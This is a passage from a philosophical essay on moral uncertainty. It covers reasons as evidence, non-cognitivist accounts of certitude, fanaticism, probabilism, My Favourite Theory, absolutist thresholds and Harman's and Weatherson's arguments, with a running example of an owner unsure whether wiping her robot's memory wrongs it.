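Brunero's *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations* gives a later example that is designed to block the reply altogether. You are choosing a film for yourself and five friends, and the cinema is showing only two, A and B. You know nothing about either, except that Harold, one of the friends, strongly prefers B. Whenever Harold strongly prefers a film, everybody else hates it. His enjoyment counts as much as anyone's, so his preference is a reason to choose B. But it is also good evidence that you ought to choose A. Since you have to choose one, anything that makes it more likely that you ought to choose A makes it less likely that you ought to choose B.

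Kearns and Star could say that the films might be equally good, in which case you would be free to choose either. The probability that you ought to choose A and the probability that you ought to choose B could then both rise if a tie became less likely. But Harold's preference makes it almost certain that you ought to choose A, so the probability that you ought to choose B must be close to zero.

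Kearns and Star could instead leave out Harold's record, as they did with Dad's. His preference would then count as evidence for B, but that evidence would be too strong, because his preference would be the only thing you knew about either film, when in fact it is one person's preference out of six. Kearns and Star acknowledge a similar worry about the present, that a light reason may come out as a heavy one if you leave out what you know about Dad. They don't claim to have solved this.

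Brunero also gives an example of evidence that isn't a reason. Suppose you have promised to do something. Learning that there is no reason *not* to do it makes it more likely that you ought to, but the absence of reasons against an act doesn't seem to be a further reason for it. Kearns and Star reply that it can be one, and that people seem to cite it when they explain what they are doing by saying "Why not?". It is more natural to treat it as what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls an *enabler*, a fact that lets another fact count as a reason without being a reason itself. Otherwise you would have two reasons to do what you promised, the promise and the absence of reasons against keeping it.

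The theory has a more serious problem with importance. It can often account for importance indirectly, because weighty considerations usually determine what you ought to do. John's agony makes it very likely that you ought to help him, while an offer of five pounds makes it only slightly more likely. But the owner's 0.1 probability that she objectively ought not to wipe the robot's memory would be the same whether the possible wrong had a weight of 90 or 90,000. If the strength of a reason depends only on that probability, her reason not to wipe the memory is equally strong in both cases, which can't be right.

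Kearns and Star could say that their "ought" is evidence-relative. On that reading, a 0.1 chance of a wrong of weight 90,000 makes it practically certain that she ought not to risk it, so her reason would be very strong. But to work out what she ought to do on her evidence, she must first combine how likely the wrong is with how bad it would be. The theory would then depend on a separate measure of importance, so it couldn't explain all weight in terms of probability.

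### If moral judgements are desires

Smith's own argument was against *non-cognitivism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that people typically use moral sentences to express something other than beliefs. On a simple version of the theory, to judge that it is wrong to wipe the robot's memory is to want not to wipe it.

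Cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs, can easily distinguish certainty from importance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, that how strongly a person believes a moral claim can vary independently of how much importance the claim gives to something. The owner's belief is weak, but it is a belief that the wrong would be grave.

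A desire doesn't obviously have separate features to represent certitude and importance. It varies in strength, and its strength can be more or less stable over time. Stability can represent robustness, but that leaves only strength to represent both certitude and importance. If the owner has a mild desire not to wipe the robot's memory, that could mean she is sure that wiping it would be slightly wrong, or that she half suspects it would be gravely wrong. Non-cognitivists can't use stability to represent certitude, because the owner and her neighbour are equally sure but differ in how easily they would change their minds.

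If to value something is to *want to want* it, then the strength of the higher desire could be a person's certitude, and the strength of the desire she wants to have could be importance. But Smith thinks this choice is arbitrary, because one could just as well swap them. It also gives the wrong results. A desire that she merely wants to have can't move her to act, so only the higher desire would, and great confidence about something minor would always defeat faint confidence about something major.

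Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, replies that non-cognitivists can appeal to beliefs as well as desires. Suppose the owner wants to do whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend, and believes to some degree that this advisor would tell her to leave the robot's memory alone. Her certitude is the strength of that belief. Importance is how strongly she thinks the advisor would approve or disapprove. Ridge argues that this is still a form of non-cognitivism because her own desire determines which kind of advisor is ideal for her, and other people may want to follow a different kind.

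Lenman's solution is similar, except that the advisor is a cleverer and better informed version of oneself. He is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether the improved Lenman would think it was time he got married. Lenman also separates certitude and importance from how much a person cares about following the advice. The owner could be certain that her improved self would strongly want her to keep a promise, and still not care much about keeping it. That would be weakness of will, not a sign that she was unsure of the duty or thought it minor.

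Ridge's account has difficulty with doubt about which advisor to follow. Suppose the neighbour can't decide between an advisor who is fully informed and one who is also compassionate, and he thinks the two would disagree about robots. On this account, his preference for one kind of advisor isn't a belief, so there is nothing for him to be 60 per cent sure of. Ridge replies that this affects very few judgements, and that ordinary people may not understand the question of how confident they are in their own conception of goodness. But the neighbour's doubt seems easy to understand. Lenman would let him ask whether a fully informed advisor would endorse following fully informed advice, but this may not settle his doubt, because each advisor might recommend himself.

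The philosophers Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson have argued against these replies for years. They criticised Ridge's approach in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009), and in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017) they argued that non-cognitivists have particular trouble accounting for a person's confidence in her most basic moral judgements. In *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020), they and Stina Björkholm argued that a later version of Ridge's account has severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid.

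Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, defends a different solution, which uses an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls *being for*. On this approach, to judge that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people who steal. How strongly one is for blaming them can represent certitude, and how much blame one is for can represent importance. Sepielli also argues that any non-cognitivist can solve this problem if they can solve an older one, which is to explain how people can accept sentences such as "if it is wrong to wipe the robot's memory, it is wrong to sell the robot" without disapproving of either act. Bykvist and Olson reply in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that the proposal shares many of the problems of other non-cognitivist accounts and has others of its own.

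Makins (2021) suggests in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that attitudes have more structure than Smith noticed. Spinoza observed that we can love and hate a thing at the same time, and compared this to doubt. If a person can have mixed feelings about an act, how mixed those feelings are may differ from how strong they are.

Lenman, Ridge and Sepielli all accept that people can be unsure about something important, and they try to explain how. Non-cognitivists may yet find an account that works. If no version of non-cognitivism can explain it, we should have less confidence in non-cognitivism, because doubting the theory is much easier than believing that the owner's certainty about her promise and her suspicion about the robot are the same kind of judgement.

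### Finding out before acting

The owner's two duties also give her different reasons to investigate. Suppose keeping the ladder until Sunday would let her finish painting a wall, which is worth 12 to her. The promise counts for 9 against this, so the averaging rule favours keeping the ladder by 3. Suppose wiping the robot's memory would cure its fault, which is also worth 12. The possible wrong counts for 9 against this, so the rule favours wiping the memory, also by 3.

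Suppose she could find out for certain whether wiping the memory is wrong. She has a 0.9 chance of learning that it isn't, in which case she would wipe the memory and gain 12. Otherwise, she would leave the robot alone and score 0. On average, she would get 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 3 if she didn't find out, so finding out is worth up to 7.8 units of trouble to her. Investigating whether she should keep her promise is worth nothing, because she is already certain.

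If she had recorded only that each duty had a strength of 9, she would have lost this difference. She can use the averaging rule and still preserve it, as long as she keeps the credence and the weight separate and counts "find out first" as one of her options.

She is unlikely to get a certain answer, but even a partial one can be useful if it might change what she does. Wiping the memory scores better than leaving it alone as long as her credence that wiping is wrong is below 12 ÷ 90, or about 0.13. Suppose an article is equally likely to move her credence to 0.05 or to 0.15. At 0.05 she would wipe the memory, for an average score of 7.5, and at 0.15 she would leave it alone and score 0. Reading the article first therefore gives her an average of 3.75, compared with 3 if she wipes the memory without reading it, so she should read it if the trouble of doing so counts for less than 0.75. If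 the article could move her credence only to 0.08 or 0.12, she would wipe the memory in either case, and her only reason to read it would be curiosity.

What she should look into depends on what she doubts. If she doesn't know whether the robot's memory contains anything more than a map of the flat, she can ask the manufacturer. If she doubts that erasing the memories of something that feels nothing could be wrong, the manufacturer can't help her, and she would do better to test the principle against other cases or talk to someone who rejects it.

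She may also have a reason to act reversibly. Suppose she can copy the memory before wiping it, which is a burden of weight 3, and expects to learn within a year whether wiping it was wrong. If it was wrong, she will restore the memory, which will bring back the fault and leave her with no lasting gain. She will also have done a lesser wrong, of weight 10, by leaving the robot without its memory for a year. Making the copy gives her 0.9 × (12 − 3) + 0.1 × (−10 − 3), or 6.8 on average, compared with 3 for wiping the memory for good. She might also do well to wait if the fault is not getting worse. She has no such reason to keep the ladder reversibly or to put off deciding about it, because she has no doubt about her duty to keep the promise.

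Robustness matters here because it affects how much the owner can expect to learn. Her neighbour has the same credence, but after thirty years he doesn't expect anything he reads to change it much. If he owned the robot and gave the fault and the possible wrong the same weights as she does, he would have little reason to investigate further. Copying its memory would probably waste 3, since he would never expect to restore the copy.

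## Does a duty bind only above some level of confidence?

The owner's credence in a duty will rarely fall to zero, however much she finds out. This causes trouble when the possible duty is very weighty. Suppose her father needs a lift to hospital, and she is certain that she has a duty of weight 50 to take him. Her robot's charger works only while somebody holds the plug in, so if she goes out, the battery will run down and the robot will lose its memory. She has a credence of 0.0001 that letting this happen would be a wrong of weight 1,000,000. If she goes by expected choiceworthiness, the possible wrong counts for 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100, which is more than 50, so she should stay at home and hold the plug.

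A moral view that someone hardly believes can determine what she does, because so much is at stake if it is true. Philosophers call this the problem of *fanaticism*. Szabo and colleagues illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are at home. On a utilitarian view, the left-hand room is slightly better, because the robot would save two people on average there, so left is scored at −1 and right at −2. On a view that includes an almost absolute duty to save someone in plain danger, left is scored at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian view and only 0.01 in the duty-based view, because nearly everyone it works for is a utilitarian. But the averages, weighted by credence,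 are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot enters the right-hand room.

Szabo and his co-authors suggest replacing the average with the median. For each option, we order the values the views assign it from lowest to highest, weight each by the view's credence, and take the middle one. For both rooms that is the utilitarian value, so the robot goes left. This prevents fanaticism, but when there are only two views, the median always comes from the one with more than half the credence, so the robot would ignore the duty-based view as completely at a credence of 0.49 as at 0.01. Part of their argument is that a view with little public support shouldn't override everybody else's. That is a good point about a robot that serves the public, but here the doubts all belong to the owner, who doesn't have to be fair to each of her hunches.

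She also can't escape by pointing out that her credence is tiny. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) retells Nick Bostrom's story of a mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks the promise is to be true, then raises his offer until it outweighs the doubt. They settle on 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Anybody could do the same with duties. However small the owner's credence, her friend can describe a wrong grave enough to outweigh her doubt.

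### Ignoring very small chances

The obvious response is to ignore possibilities that are too unlikely. Danaher discusses the chance that rocks are conscious and that standing on them causes them tremendous pain. It would be absurd to let this possibility control where we walk. Dan Moller thinks we should ignore infinitesimal moral risks, as we do in other decisions. Jonathan Matheson similarly thinks we should attend to significant risks but not marginal ones.

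How large does a risk have to be before it is significant? Some people think the chance that a robot is conscious is as negligible as the chance that a rock is. According to Danaher, the philosopher Nicholas Agar would let the answer vary from person to person, so that someone with serious doubts about robots should act on them and someone without such doubts needn't. This is sensible, but it leaves the threshold unclear, because two people who both put the chance that a robot is conscious at 0.01 could still disagree about whether that is a serious doubt.

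Danaher suggests that we may not need a cutoff. The argument about rocks seems absurd only because we assume that taking it seriously would mean changing how we live. Perhaps the chance that rocks are conscious is so small, and the benefits of carrying on as normal are so great, that we should carry on even after counting the risk. We also have no more reason to think a conscious rock would hate being stood on than to think it would enjoy it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out for the robot, because a whimper is at least some evidence of pain and none of pleasure.

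This is probably the right answer about rocks, but it doesn't help show that the owner should go to the hospital, because she has already counted the downside of staying at home as 50.

Adopting a cutoff creates other problems. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a new missile. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building full of civilians. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people in it or one with 101. Suppose commanders may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris can't ignore the 0.004 chance of killing 100 people, so he may not fire. Doris has a 0.002 chance of killing 99 people and a 0.002 chance of killing 101. She can ignore both, so she may fire.

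The owner could make the same mistake. She might assign a probability of 0.002 to each of ten theories on which shoving her robot is wrong, dismiss them one at a time, and overlook their total of 0.02. She can avoid this by adding the probabilities of all the theories on which an act is wrong before comparing the total with the cutoff.

Other problems remain even if Doris adds correctly. Below the cutoff, she would have no reason to prefer a one in a million chance of killing someone to a one in a thousand chance, or to care whether the accident would kill one person or a whole town. Barrington also points out that someone who treats a possibility as having no chance won't bet on it, whatever the odds. If Doris ignored the chance of a malfunction, she would turn down a £1 ticket that paid £1 million if her missile hit a building, even though the ticket would be worth about £4,000 on average.

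### The casuists' rules

A cutoff for negligible risks doesn't affect most doubtful duties. On other views, the cutoff is much higher, and a duty binds fully above it and not at all below it. The casuists, Catholic theologians so called because they applied moral principles to particular cases, developed several such rules in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina wrote that it is permissible to follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion counted as probable if it had arguments or authorities behind it that could persuade many sensible people, whether or not it was more likely than not to be true. On the usual view, the agreement of five or six learned theologians was enough. Suppose a man wants to eat meat late on a Thursday night and isn't sure whether Friday, when he must abstain, has begun.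 Under Medina's rule, he may eat if he has solid grounds for thinking it is still Thursday, even if it is more likely to be Friday.

This rule became known as *probabilism*. Its rivals put the line elsewhere. The theologians didn't use figures, so the last column here is a rough translation into credences:

| Rule | When a person may do the doubtful act | Credence in the duty at which she may still do it |
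|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism (follow the safer opinion) | Only if there is no real doubt that it is permissible | Close to 0 |
| Probabiliorism (follow the more probable opinion) | If it is more probably permissible than not | Below 0.5 |
| Aequiprobabilism | If it is about as probably permissible as not | Up to about 0.5 |
| Probabilism | If there are solid grounds for thinking it permissible | Can be well above 0.5 |
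| Laxism | If there is even a slight case that it is permissible | Close to 1 |

The owner's credence in the duty that the indirect argument supports was 0.44. Tutiorism would require her to stop mistreating her robot, while every other view in the table would permit her to continue.

The Holy See condemned both laxism and the absolute form of tutiorism. Probabilism was common teaching among Catholic theologians by about 1600, but Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* for encouraging moral laxity. His worry is understandable, because an opinion could count as probable if five or six learned theologians held it, and many opinions could meet that standard.

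The best argument for probabilism is that a law doesn't bind people until the lawgiver has made it known well enough, and the lawgiver hasn't done that if there are solid grounds for thinking that no law forbids the act. Aequiprobabilists replied that this shows only that the lawgiver has *probably* not made the law known well enough, so we still have to ask whether such a law binds. The argument is fairly convincing about fasting, where the Church could have published a clearer rule. It is much less convincing about cruelty, because if the robot suffers when its owner shoves it, it suffers whether or not anybody has made the rule against shoving clear.

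The probabilists didn't apply their rule to cases involving another person's established rights. If someone had certainly owed a debt but wasn't sure he had paid it, the prevailing view was that he had to pay at least part of it, in proportion to the doubt. So for debts, they accepted something like the proportional discount that they rejected for other duties. The exception wouldn't help the robot, because the owner is unsure whether it has any rights, so none are established.

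### Following the most credible theory

My Favourite Theory, a modern rule of this kind, tells people to follow whichever moral theory they have most credence in and disregard the others. A duty binds fully if it belongs to that theory and otherwise not at all. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson says the rule describes how many people deal with moral doubt. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly, though they would admit they might be wrong.

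The rule's main attraction is that it works even for theories that share no scale, because, unlike averaging, it doesn't require converting one theory's values into another's.

Doing whatever is most likely to be right looks like a simpler alternative, but it can lead to circular choices. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. There is then a two-thirds chance that A is better than B, and the same chance that B is better than C and that C is better than A. She could keep paying a little to swap one option for another that is probably better, and end up with the option she started with. Her favourite theory, by contrast, ranks the options in one consistent order.

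The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which wiping her robot's memory is worth 5 and leaving it alone is worth 4, and a credence of 0.4 in another on which wiping it is worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth 4. Her favourite theory slightly favours wiping the memory, but the other is strongly against it, and on average wiping it scores 3.4 and leaving it alone scores 4. Gustafsson replies that we can't say more is at stake on one theory than on the other without the exchange rate that the rule was meant to avoid. His reply is fair when the choice is between Kant's theory and utilitarianism, but not when her two theories differ only about whether robots matter, because a dog's pain can then serve as the unit for both.

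Another objection is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. William MacAskill responded with an example about *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.9 in prioritarianism and 0.1 in utilitarianism. She isn't sure how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off, so she divides her 0.9 equally among ten versions of prioritarianism. If she might face a choice on which the versions disagree, each counts as a separate theory with a credence of 0.09. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she should do what it requires even when that is wrong according to all ten versions of prioritarianism.

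Gustafsson says that people who find this absurd must be assuming one of two things. They may think that she should do what is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead to cyclic choices. Or they may think that the ten versions should count as one theory, in which case there is a correct way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This defence is weaker because nobody can say what the correct way is.

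Gustafsson now rejects the rule for a different reason, which doesn't involve comparing theories. Suppose you find theories A and B equally likely. You are about to read an article that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which. If it favours A, you will then choose between a bold act worth 5 on A and 1 on B, and a safe act worth 4 on both. If it favours B, the bold act will be worth 5 on B and 1 on A. Following your favourite theory means taking the bold act in either case.

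If A is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the article will favour A, and by symmetry the same holds for B. So the two plans compare like this:

| Plan | Average value if A is true | Average value if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bold act | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always take the safe act | 4 | 4 |

You know before you open the article that the bold plan is worse on both of the theories you take seriously. Gustafsson thinks no acceptable rule could require you to follow such a plan. He also constructs a more complicated case in which your options don't depend on the contents of an article about ethics, since that dependence may seem strange.

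You could avoid the result by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, but then you would have to disregard what you learned from the article, which doesn't seem conscientious. MacAskill and his co-authors recommend a voting method and a rescaling of values when theories are hard to compare, and Gustafsson shows that both have the same defect. He thinks any rule that avoids comparing theories will have it, unless the rule lets options that are no longer available affect what you should do now. If he is right, avoiding an exchange rate has a drawback too.

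### Two acts that are permissible only separately

Some moral theories contain *absolute* prohibitions, which no amount of good can outweigh. People who accept such a theory seem to need a threshold of risk, somewhere above zero and below certainty, at which a prohibition starts to apply. Huemer explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that if the slightest risk of breaking a promise were enough, an absolute ban on breaking promises would make every act wrong, because you might have forgotten a promise that your next act will break. If the ban applied only when you were certain to break a promise, it would hardly ever apply.

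In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a problem for any such threshold. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. You accept a theory on which you ought to kill a would-be murderer to save his victims but must never kill an innocent person. Each skier is probably trying to kill people, but there is a 4 per cent chance that he doesn't know what he is about to do.

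Suppose you may shoot someone if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent, and each of two skiers has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Then you may shoot either skier, whatever you do about the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent limit, so it seems you may not shoot both.

Huemer applies the same reasoning to criminal trials. If courts convict only when they are more than 99 per cent sure of guilt, each conviction may be acceptable. But if their confidence were always just above that threshold, about ten in every thousand people they convicted would be innocent. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent would then seem committed to opposing the whole system, though not any single verdict.

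The casuists had noticed a similar difficulty. A probabilist priest could eat meat if it was probable that Friday was over, and he could put off Friday's evening prayers if it was probable that Friday wasn't over. He couldn't do both on the same night, because he would then certainly neglect one of the two duties. The probabilists added an exception for such cases.

The averaging rule avoids this problem. Shooting both skiers doubles the expected number of innocent people you kill, but it also doubles the number you save, so if it is worth shooting one, it is worth shooting both.

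In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that a threshold view can avoid the problem if the ban on killing rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to your taking a 4 per cent risk that *he* is innocent, but neither can object to the 7.84 per cent risk that at least one of them is, because no particular person bears that risk. You may therefore shoot both. The same reply would work for the courts, since each defendant faces only the risk in his own trial.

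I find this a convincing explanation of why the two risks shouldn't be added together, but it works less well when both risks concern the same person. If you do two things today that each have a 4 per cent chance of breaking a promise to your sister, she can surely object to the combined risk.

Tarsney replies differently in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. He thinks you face two choices, one about each skier, and that morality assesses only single choices. Since you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, and the 7.84 per cent is irrelevant. Jackson and Smith had anticipated this reply with a case in which you are such a good shot that you could hit both skiers with one bullet, so that shooting both would be a single choice.

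Tarsney says this would still be two choices. He compares it to using a machine with four buttons. The red button tells your friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and gives it to charity, the yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. If you press yellow, you have moved your finger only once, but you have decided both to lie and to steal.

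He admits that this has an awkward consequence. Suppose you can't shoot the skiers separately, and can only kill both with one bullet or let all twenty victims die. Shooting is now a single choice with a 7.84 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so you may not shoot. But if somebody then gave you the means to shoot each skier separately, you would be permitted to use the single bullet.

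He accepts this because he thinks every absolutist must accept something at least as odd. Suppose you may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then surely a thousand people may each do this separately, and one person may do it a thousand times over her life, a thousand times at once, or by pressing a single button. She is then 99.996 per cent certain to kill at least one innocent person. It hardly seems to matter if she learns that exactly ten will die, which is the average she would have expected, or if she learns their names. But now she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute prohibition rules out.

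Tarsney would stop at the single button. Someone who relies on individual objections would presumably stop at the names, since until then each person faces only a 1 per cent risk. But that would mean you would be allowed to kill the ten as long as you avoided finding out who they were, which Tarsney finds extremely implausible.

Doubt about a moral argument differs from doubt about the skiers, whose intentions are independent of each other. If the owner has a credence of 0.04 in an argument that shoving her robot is wrong, the argument applies equally to every shove, so the chance that at least one of a thousand shoves is wrong is still 0.04. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore permit both each shove and the whole series. But if the argument is sound, she will have done a thousand wrongs instead of one, and a view based only on her credence leaves out this difference.

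### Where the line could fall

It is unclear why a duty that binds at a credence of 0.28 should disappear at 0.27, or why the line shouldn't be at 0.4 instead. Tarsney offers an answer that doesn't depend on picking a number. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The tails ticket loses if the coin lands heads, but it gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. It therefore *stochastically dominates* the heads ticket, which means it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. It is hard to see what good reason anyone could have to choose the heads ticket.

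Suppose you have a ticket to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as better than either of these outcomes, and breaking one as worse than either. If there is a 0.5 chance that you promised, painting and the game are equally likely to be worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while going to the game has a 0.5 chance of breaking a promise. Painting therefore dominates, and you should paint. If the chance that you promised is 0.49, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance.

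The reasoning is the same if your doubt is about morality. In another version, you know that you said yes to Petunia, but you were in hospital on strong painkillers when you did, and you aren't sure whether such a promise binds you. The threshold is again 0.5. It can move if you are unsure how much you would enjoy yourself. For example, it falls to 0.4 if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable afternoon.

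Tarsney notes that this agrees with probabiliorism in the simple cases. It also explains why the threshold is 0.5, which the theologians' rule didn't. But he concedes that 0.5 is far too lenient for serious duties. For example, a judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 0.49 chance of being innocent. He regards the result as a minimum, to which people could add stricter principles.

The argument also assumes that fulfilling a duty is enormously valuable. This may be true of keeping some promises, but the owner doesn't achieve anything that valuable every time she refrains from shoving her robot. If leaving it alone has the same modest value whether or not robots matter, and shoving it is slightly more convenient, then leaving it alone never dominates unless she is certain that shoving is wrong. Tarsney says the argument doesn't need this assumption for people who are also unsure about many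 other things that affect the value of their options. For them, the confidence threshold can be far below 0.5, and it is lower when the possible wrong is graver and higher when avoiding it requires a greater sacrifice.

A line that moves in this way is more plausible than a fixed one. Around 1900 some Catholic theologians proposed a similar rule, called compensationism. It required an act to do more good the more important the possible law was, and the less probable the opinion that one may ignore it. Barrington's own theory for absolutists also considers how serious the possible wrong is. He would first rule out any act whose *expected* violation of duty is too great, and then choose the best of the remaining acts. If the limit were 5, for example, a possible wrong of weight 100 would rule out an act at any credence above 0.05, while a wrong of weight 10 would rule it out only above 0.5.

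But the more closely the confidence threshold follows the stakes, the less it does to prevent fanaticism. The possible wrong to the robot with the failing battery has an expected weight of 100, so a limit of 5 on expected weight would forbid the owner to drive to the hospital. To permit the drive, a threshold view has to say that the threshold falls as the stakes rise, but never below some minimum.

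A threshold view also has to explain how strongly duties bind above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every duty above it binds fully. Then a duty of weight 50 that someone is 51 per cent confident she has should defeat a duty of weight 49 that she is certain she has, which is hard to believe. Seth Lazar has a more gradual view about killing. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, as far as the killer could tell, that the victim was innocent, because it shows greater disrespect and leaves people less secure. On his view, shooting an innocent skier after judging that there was a 40 per cent chance he was innocent would be worse than doing so after judging that the chance was 4 per cent, and there need be no sudden change at 5 per cent.

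One could also measure a risk by how abnormal the harm would be, rather than how probable. Martin Smith (2024) uses this distinction in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* to approach puzzles about imposing risks on people. If abnormality is the right measure, two small risks needn't add up to a larger one, which might help with the skiers. I doubt it would help with moral arguments, because it isn't abnormal for a philosopher's argument to be wrong.

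I think the best reason for a minimum is that people's tiny credences are unreliable. The owner can tell a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.4, but not 0.0001 from 0.0000001. With a wrong of weight 1,000,000, those two tiny credences give results of 100 and 0.1, so she shouldn't leave her father without a lift because the calculation came to 100. The minimum would apply to hunches, which most tiny credences in enormous duties are, but not to small chances backed by good evidence. If a drug has killed one patient in 10,000 in a study of several million, a doctor should take that seriously.

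Even a hunch can decide between options that are otherwise equal. The owner should take her father to the hospital, but if her neighbour offers to come round and hold the plug, she may as well accept.

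## Does doubt about morality change what one ought to do at all?

Averaging, cutoffs and My Favourite Theory have different implications for what the robot's owner should do, but they all start from her credences in moral claims. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. They agree that she should take account of her doubts about what the robot is like and what will happen if she shoves it, but they think her doubts about morality itself usually make no difference to what she ought to do.

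### A minor duty and a possible grave wrong

Harman describes someone called B, who is 90 per cent sure that an act is morally required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong. B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the act is deeply wrong. What should B do?

There is an intuitive case that B should refrain. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and a 10 per cent chance of doing something terrible is a lot to risk for a minor duty. If the act did turn out to be deeply wrong, B could hardly justify it to the victim by citing a belief that it was required. Harman calls this way of thinking *uncertaintism*.

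She argues that the view has a consequence its supporters haven't acknowledged, which is that someone who does a terrible thing while certain that it is his duty isn't to blame. If someone's moral credences determine what he ought to do when he is unsure, they must also determine it when he is certain. So someone who is certain of a terrible moral view ought to act on it. But we don't blame people for doing what they ought to have done given everything they believed. For example, a woman isn't to blame for poisoning her dying husband if she had every reason to think the poison was the cure.

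In Harman's example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's money is at stake. He would be ashamed to refuse. Harman thinks Max is still to blame for murder, and his case seems as clear as any. Harman therefore concludes that uncertaintism, the view that what people ought to do usually depends on their moral beliefs and their confidence in them, is false.

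The wife had no idea that she was giving her husband poison, and this is enough to excuse her, even if she wasn't ignorant of any moral truth. Max doesn't have her excuse, because he knows that he is killing innocent people. On Harman's view, people are to blame when they act wrongly because they don't care enough about the things that in fact matter. Max may care a great deal about doing the right thing, but he doesn't care enough about the people he kills.

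Harman considers the objection that Max can't have thought about his views properly, and is to blame only for how he came by them. She answers that this would make him guilty only of careless thinking, when he is guilty of murder. She also thinks that people can reflect on morality a normal amount, listen to the other side and still end up with terrible views, because ethics is hard.

She proposes *actualism* instead of uncertaintism. On this view, what people ought to do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on what morality actually requires, but usually not on what they think it requires. So she thinks Barbara shouldn't shoot when a cleaner may be behind the targets, but Bob should teach his daughter to drive despite his moral doubts.

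Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he must beat slaves who disobey and 10 per cent sure that beating them is deeply wrong. He plainly shouldn't beat them. His case looks harder for Harman because it is natural to think that he should stop because of his doubts. Harman says he shouldn't beat them because he knows that he would be beating captive people, and that is wrong. Her explanation has an advantage over the averaging rule, under which Bernard would have less reason to stop as his doubts faded.

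### Caring about rightness

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would motivate a morally cautious person. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. She obviously must not use it. Martha would like a steak. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and the example stipulates that she is right. The question is whether Martha should order tofu for the same reason that Carla should leave out the sweetener.

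Weatherson thinks doubt about morality doesn't change what one ought to do. He compares Martha with a man walking home past an art gallery. A colleague has told the man that appreciating beauty is part of what makes a life go well. He is almost sure the colleague is wrong, and the example again assumes he is right. Art doesn't move him, so he walks on. This seems perfectly rational, though a visit would be almost no trouble and he can't rule out that it would make his life better. To go in, he would have to want a good life, *whatever that turns out to be*, and not just the health, happiness and friendship that actually make up a good life for him.

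Martha would need a similarly strange motive. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the story she doesn't have to. So she could turn down the steak only out of concern for rightness as such. Weatherson borrows Michael Smith's idea that this concern is a kind of fetish. A good person who dives into a river to save a child does it for the child, not because it is the right thing to do.

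He also argues that the simplest rule of moral caution defeats itself. Suppose it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when you have an option that is definitely permissible. If Martha knows this rule, and knows that she is only almost sure that eating steak is permissible, she can deduce that eating it is wrong for her. But then she is no longer almost sure that it is permissible. Anyone who knew the rule would have to be certain about every question of this kind, which is absurd when the questions are so hard.

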